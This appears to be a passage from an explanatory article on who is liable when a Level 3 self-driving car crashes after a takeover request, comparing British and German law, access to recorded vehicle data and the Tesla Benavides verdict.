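Nobody in Britain can yet rely on the immunity. Many of the Act's provisions were still not in force in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. The government has brought some parts forward, including a permit scheme for driverless passenger services, announced in the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). But Parliament still has to approve the principles that define how safely a self-driving car must drive. In October the industry body techUK expected a further consultation around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

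In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) forecasts more vaguely that approved cars will spread "from 2027 onwards". The government could easily miss its 2027 target because a consultation, more regulations and a vote in Parliament are still to come.

### Germany's driver who may look away

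German law has had rules for Level 3 since 21 June 2017, according to a paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament. They are still in the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended in May 2026. Whoever switches on the automated function is legally still the driver, even while the car steers itself.

This driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over again "without delay". They must take over when the car signals them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. If the function works only on dry roads and heavy snow starts to fall, a driver who keeps reading until the car signals has probably broken this rule.

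A driver with only Level 2 assistance is not permitted to look away. Doing so can still count as negligence, according to an official evaluation of the 2017 rules published by the Bundestag.

The act requires the car to recognise when the driver needs to steer and to signal this "with sufficient time in reserve", but it doesn't say how many seconds are sufficient. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the consumer federation vzbv had already criticised the draft for not defining a timely request.

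Germany's reform left the existing liability system in place, as the reinsurer Gen Re explains. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without being at fault, so a victim can claim compensation without waiting for blame to be settled. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they weren't to blame.

### A collision after three seconds

Suppose a car issues a takeover request and hits a stationary van three seconds later. The person behind the wheel, who is sober and hasn't tampered with anything, responds one second after the crash. That four-second response time is slower than the 2.72-second average in the takeover experiments, but far from unusual.

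In a Level 2 car, the request makes little difference, because the driver should have been watching the van all along. A driver who could see the van clearly for eight seconds would probably bear most of the responsibility. If the car swerved towards the van just as it sounded the alert, even an attentive driver might have been too late, and the case against the manufacturer would be much stronger. In the United States a jury could divide the fault, and nobody could predict the percentages with much confidence.

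Under the British Act, once it is in force, the person would probably have committed no driving offence. UN rules normally give a Level 3 driver ten seconds, and a collision after three seconds would fall well within a transition period of that length. The person's slow response wouldn't matter, and the authorities would instead ask the company why its car gave so little warning. But the person would have to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. Britain has also not yet authorised a car that would show how long a transition period might be in practice.

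The German driver would probably not be at fault either, though they remain the driver throughout. In German law, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, and four seconds may be prompt for someone who was lawfully reading. Three seconds hardly looks like "sufficient time in reserve". The keeper's insurer would pay the victim and could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The main uncertainty is whether something obvious should have alerted the driver before the request did. The statute sets no time limit, so a court would also have to decide how quickly the driver needed to respond.

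The answers change if the collision comes after twelve seconds and the person is still reading. A ten-second transition period would have ended, so the British user would normally have lost the immunity. The German driver would have broken the duty to take over. Both could still argue that the car should have been slowing to a stop by then.

### Who can see the recorded data?

What happened within a few seconds decides these cases, so the outcome may depend on who holds the car's records. Under UN Regulation 157, Level 3 cars must record when the automation was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. According to Gen Re, Germany's 2017 reform also required a "black box" that shows whether the driver or the software was in control, so that investigators can establish responsibility.

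The German act requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, software version, weather and commands sent from outside. The keeper must save them after accidents and near-accidents, among other events. The federal motor transport authority can demand the data, and so can a third party who needs them to pursue or defend a claim. However, the third party has to request them from the keeper, and the keeper may be a fleet operator that is the opposing party in the case.

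In Britain, insurers' access to vehicle data remains one of the main open issues, according to Mondaq. Insurers need to know whether a person or the software was driving before they can recover money from a manufacturer. The user-in-charge needs the same records because they have to prove that the immunity applies to them.

Benavides shows what can happen when the defendant holds the evidence. Tesla said before the trial that it couldn't find key data on what Autopilot had detected. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and it emerged that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers soon after the crash. Tesla denied hiding it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company over its conduct in the case, using the words "willful" and "deliberate".

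Even complete records leave gaps. If a log keeps only whole seconds, a recorded interval of three seconds could have lasted anywhere from just over two to just under four. Logs also don't record what the driver believed about the car. The driver's belief was central in Benavides because the plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had misled McGee.

### Does liability keep people attentive?

Some argue that the person aboard should answer for a crash because liability gives people a reason to watch the road. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association of manufacturers told the Eleventh Circuit the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. McGee, the driver in that case, chose to reach for his dropped phone, and drivers who expect someone else to pay damages have less reason to avoid doing the same.

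The threat of liability can plausibly discourage deliberate choices such as drinking or hanging a weight on the steering wheel. It does much less to prevent lapses that people don't choose or notice. Fear of a lawsuit would hardly have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track who crashed with their eyes on the road, since drivers already have a strong reason not to crash. Punishing such lapses means punishing people for failing at a task that few can perform.

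The share of crash losses that manufacturers pay also affects what they build. Suppose fitting a better driver monitor to a fleet of a million cars costs $40 million, or $40 per car, and would prevent six crashes that each cause $10 million in losses. The monitor is worth fitting, because it would prevent $60 million in losses. But a manufacturer that pays only 33% of those losses would save $19.8 million, so liability alone gives it no reason to fit the monitor, and the drivers who bear the other 67% can't redesign the car.

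In the Tesla appeal, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers makes this argument about incentives (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Its members have an interest in large awards, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber (2026) reply that courts shouldn't create a duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The three attorneys general add that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

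This worry has some merit, because a manufacturer pays for crashes that its system fails to prevent but receives nothing for those it does prevent. Very large awards could therefore make it withdraw a system that saves lives overall. But a standard that only compares a carmaker with other carmakers is too lenient, because if no carmaker fitted a good driver monitor, none would have to.

On balance, drivers should answer for risks they choose to take, and manufacturers should bear more of the liability for the inattention that their designs predictably produce. Crashes like McGee's are hard to judge because they involve both. Having a jury assign each side a percentage of the fault is crude, but fairer than an all-or-nothing rule.

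Regulators can also act before a crash, by restricting how companies market cars. In July 2026 the British government laid regulations before Parliament that reserve words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself" for authorised vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), misleading marketing can make drivers think they don't need to pay attention to the road. "Autopilot" isn't reserved, but a company that used the name in a way likely to make buyers believe an unauthorised car can drive itself could still commit a separate offence, punishable by up to two years in prison.
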